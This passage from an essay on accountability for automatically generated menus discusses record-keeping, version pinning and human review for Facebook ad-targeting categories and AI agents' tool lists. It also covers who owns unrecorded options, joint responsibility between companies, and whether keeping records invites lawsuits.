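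The approver field should distinguish "nobody" from "unknown". If the entry is "nobody", the company knows that the option went straight from the generator to the menu, and can look for others like it. "Unknown" might mean the same thing, or that an employee approved the option and has since left. When someone approves a batch, the record should include its size and how long the approval took. For example, if an employee approved 10,000 rows in four minutes, the record would show that nobody read them.

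Keeping such records takes little work, because the generator can fill in most of the fields. At 1,000 characters each, records for 3 million terms would take up about three gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. They don't need to name the users who typed the words, since a count is enough.

### Dating an option from a saved copy

When a company won't say how long it offered an option, an outsider's old list of its options can give a partial answer. The Markup's *Want to Find a Misinformed Public?* (2020) used ProPublica's list from late 2016. That list included "pseudoscience", so Facebook must have first offered the category more than three years before removing it, though it may not have offered it continuously.

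The same list doesn't show when "Jew hater" became an option. The phrase wasn't on the list, but it could still have been an option at the time unless the list was complete. A company can save a complete copy of its own menu every week and so date each new option to within seven days.

Saved copies also help when a company removes options quietly. Facebook never published a full list of the interests it removed from 2022 onwards, according to Sapiezynski and colleagues. The Markup could name some of them because it had started its own list three months earlier.

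How advertisers use an option is harder to find out. In 2020 Facebook's public advertising library didn't show which groups each advertisement targeted, so The Markup couldn't tell how many advertisers had used the "pseudoscience" option. X, formerly Twitter, publishes the keywords its advertisers choose. AI Forensics' *When Personal Becomes Profitable* (2025) used them to show that major brands were targeting people by politics, religion, health and sexual orientation. The energy company TotalEnergies, for example, had excluded people interested in Green politicians.

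### Keeping track of an agent's tools

An agent's tool list is short enough for a company to keep a complete record of it. For the helpdesk agent, the administrator would save the full text of the four approved tools, including their descriptions, inputs and labels, as well as the server's version number and the approver's name. Whenever the agent starts, a program compares the server's current list with the saved one and withholds any new or changed tool until someone approves it.

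Suppose the helpdesk company releases an update.

| Change in the update | What the comparison shows | What the administrator should do |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool, delete_closed_tickets | A new name | Leave it out, since the summary doesn't need it |
| search_tickets can now also archive what it finds | A new input | Treat it as a new tool |
| The description of list_tickets is longer | New wording | Read it, because the model acts on descriptions |
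| get_ticket now also marks the ticket as read | Nothing | Rely on a key that permits only reading |

An option's code can change while its name stays the same, and comparing lists of options won't reveal the change. If the server that provides the option runs on the company's own computers, the administrator can keep the approved version until someone has reviewed the update. But a server run by another company can change overnight at the same address. Keeping an old version also keeps its security flaws, so someone has to review updates promptly.

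It is safer to alert the administrator to every new tool, and treat it as destructive until a person has looked at it, than to send alerts only for tools identified as destructive. Yao and colleagues found that scanners can miss most destructive tools, and developers' own labels can be wrong. For an agent with 40 tools, alerting on every new tool would probably mean a few alerts a month.

Programmers already pin versions and review changes in this way for other software. The case for doing the same with agents' tools rests on that experience, not on a trial of how many deletions it prevents.

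### When approval becomes a formality

Facebook promised human review in 2017, but a year later an employee reportedly approved an advertising campaign with "White Supremacy" in its name. Critics can fairly say that reviewers sometimes approve options without properly checking them.

Review often fails because reviewers have too little time for each option. If a generator proposes 2,000 categories a day and one person reviews them in eight hours, each category gets about 14 seconds. That is enough time to recognise "Jew hater" as harmful, but not "Skrewdriver", which a reviewer who doesn't know the white supremacist band would have to look up. If looking things up raises the average to two minutes per category, one person can review 240 a day. The company then has to hire eight more reviewers, make the generator propose fewer categories, or leave some waiting for review.

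I think it is usually right to leave options unpublished until someone has reviewed them, provided that the most requested ones are reviewed first. The company will go without some useful options while they wait, but if it publishes whatever nobody has had time to read, the approval step protects no one on the busiest days. If a reviewer approves known bad entries that the company has planted as a test, they may be careless or overworked, and the recorded review times will help show which.

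### Who owns an option without a record?

Some options will have no record, because they are older than the record system or because somebody failed to record them. A simple rule for these is that whoever runs the generator owns everything it produces. Owning an option here means having to explain it, repair the harm it causes and prevent that harm from happening again, but it doesn't mean that the owner is to blame.

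Facebook has come close to accepting this. Fox Business' *Facebook Looks to Curtail Ads Targeting Users Interested in Anti-Semitic Topics* quotes Sheryl Sandberg as saying that failing to anticipate the hateful categories and failing to find them were both "on us". In 2018 Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne said that "we are ultimately responsible for the segments we make available", according to the NZ Herald. But Facebook had also long argued that complying with civil rights law was the advertisers' job, as The Markup reported. The two positions can be compatible if Facebook is responsible for the categories it offers and advertisers are responsible for how they use them. An advertiser can hardly be responsible for how Facebook made a category, though, because only Facebook can see that.

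The rule's main advantage is that a company gains nothing by losing its records. Without the rule, a company can more easily say that nobody chose an option when it knows less about where the option came from.

"Runs the generator" needs a definition, because it could describe more than one party. One company may have written the program that turned the helpdesk's operations into tools, while the administrator ran it once and has since changed jobs. The owner should be the organisation that offers the menu to people or agents, because it can withdraw an option at once. That organisation should assign ownership to a post, such as head of advertising products, so that the duty doesn't lapse when somebody leaves.

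A named owner who has no power over the options can only take the blame for them later. Before accepting the role, a person should ask whether they could remove an option today without anyone's permission, and whether they could stop the system that generates them if it kept producing more. If they lack either power, the real owner is whoever has it.

### Options that two companies made together

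The rule works less well when a harmful option arises from two companies' products together, for example when one company's tool can read files and another's can email them to a stranger. The company that connected the tools is the natural owner of the combination, since only it knew that both were there. It still needs the developers' help, because it can't fix a badly labelled tool itself.

Joint ownership works better with a written division of the work. The server's developer could agree to label destructive tools and announce changes, the host's developer to ask the user before running one of those tools, and the company using both to limit the keys, keep backups and answer to its customers. EU data protection law similarly requires companies that decide together how to use personal data to agree on who does what, but people can enforce their rights against any of the companies. That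 right matters most to the victim, who would otherwise have to work out which company was at fault before complaining.

For Xandr's audience segments, the supplier could correct the rule that put someone in "Tough Times", and the platform could take the segment off its menu. A complaint to either company should be enough to start both actions.

### Asking what allowed it

After a harmful option is discovered, a company will want to know who chose it. If a system generated the option, there may be no such person, and even when there is, identifying them can end the inquiry too soon. If investigators asked only who chose Facebook's "white genocide conspiracy theory" category, they would stop at the reviewer who approved it.

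A review that asked what allowed it would have to find out:

- why the software proposed the category
- what instructions the reviewer had, and how many other categories were in the queue that day
- why the employee who checked The Intercept's advertisement didn't object to the category
- which similar categories had come through the same process

Companies seem to skip the last question. Facebook removed the ad-targeting category "vaccine controversies" but left "pseudoscience" on sale. In April 2020 it did look further, pausing some other interests while it evaluated its list, according to The Express Tribune's *Facebook gets rid of 'pseudoscience' ad-targeting category*. Reuters noticed that "conspiracy theory" was no longer listed.

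Aviation investigators already work like this, under international rules that make preventing accidents the only purpose of an investigation. People speak more freely when their answers won't be used to punish them. A careless manager may get off lightly under this approach, so a company may need a separate disciplinary inquiry. The review should still name decisions, including giving one person 2,000 categories a day.

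Facebook's repeated removals are good evidence that deleting bad entries as they turn up doesn't solve the problem. They don't prove that a better review would have solved it, so better review of generated menus remains a recommendation.

### Do records invite lawsuits?

A company's lawyers may object to all of this, because a record that an employee saw a dangerous option and left it available is the evidence a claimant needs. The families suing Amazon, for instance, have to show what the company knew and when.

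Records can also help a company in court. In the German autocomplete case, Google escaped an order over the suggestion "fraud" by removing it promptly, and a dated record is the easiest way to prove prompt removal. A company accused of carelessness can use its records to show what it checked. The lawyers are still right that a company that keeps records and ignores them would be better off in court without them.

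A company that publishes more than its competitors also tends to attract worse publicity. AI Forensics could investigate advertisers on X because X reveals their keywords, whereas Meta discloses only basic demographics. X was therefore the platform in the headline, although Meta's advertisers may have been making similar choices. A legal duty on all large platforms to publish the same details would remove that disadvantage.
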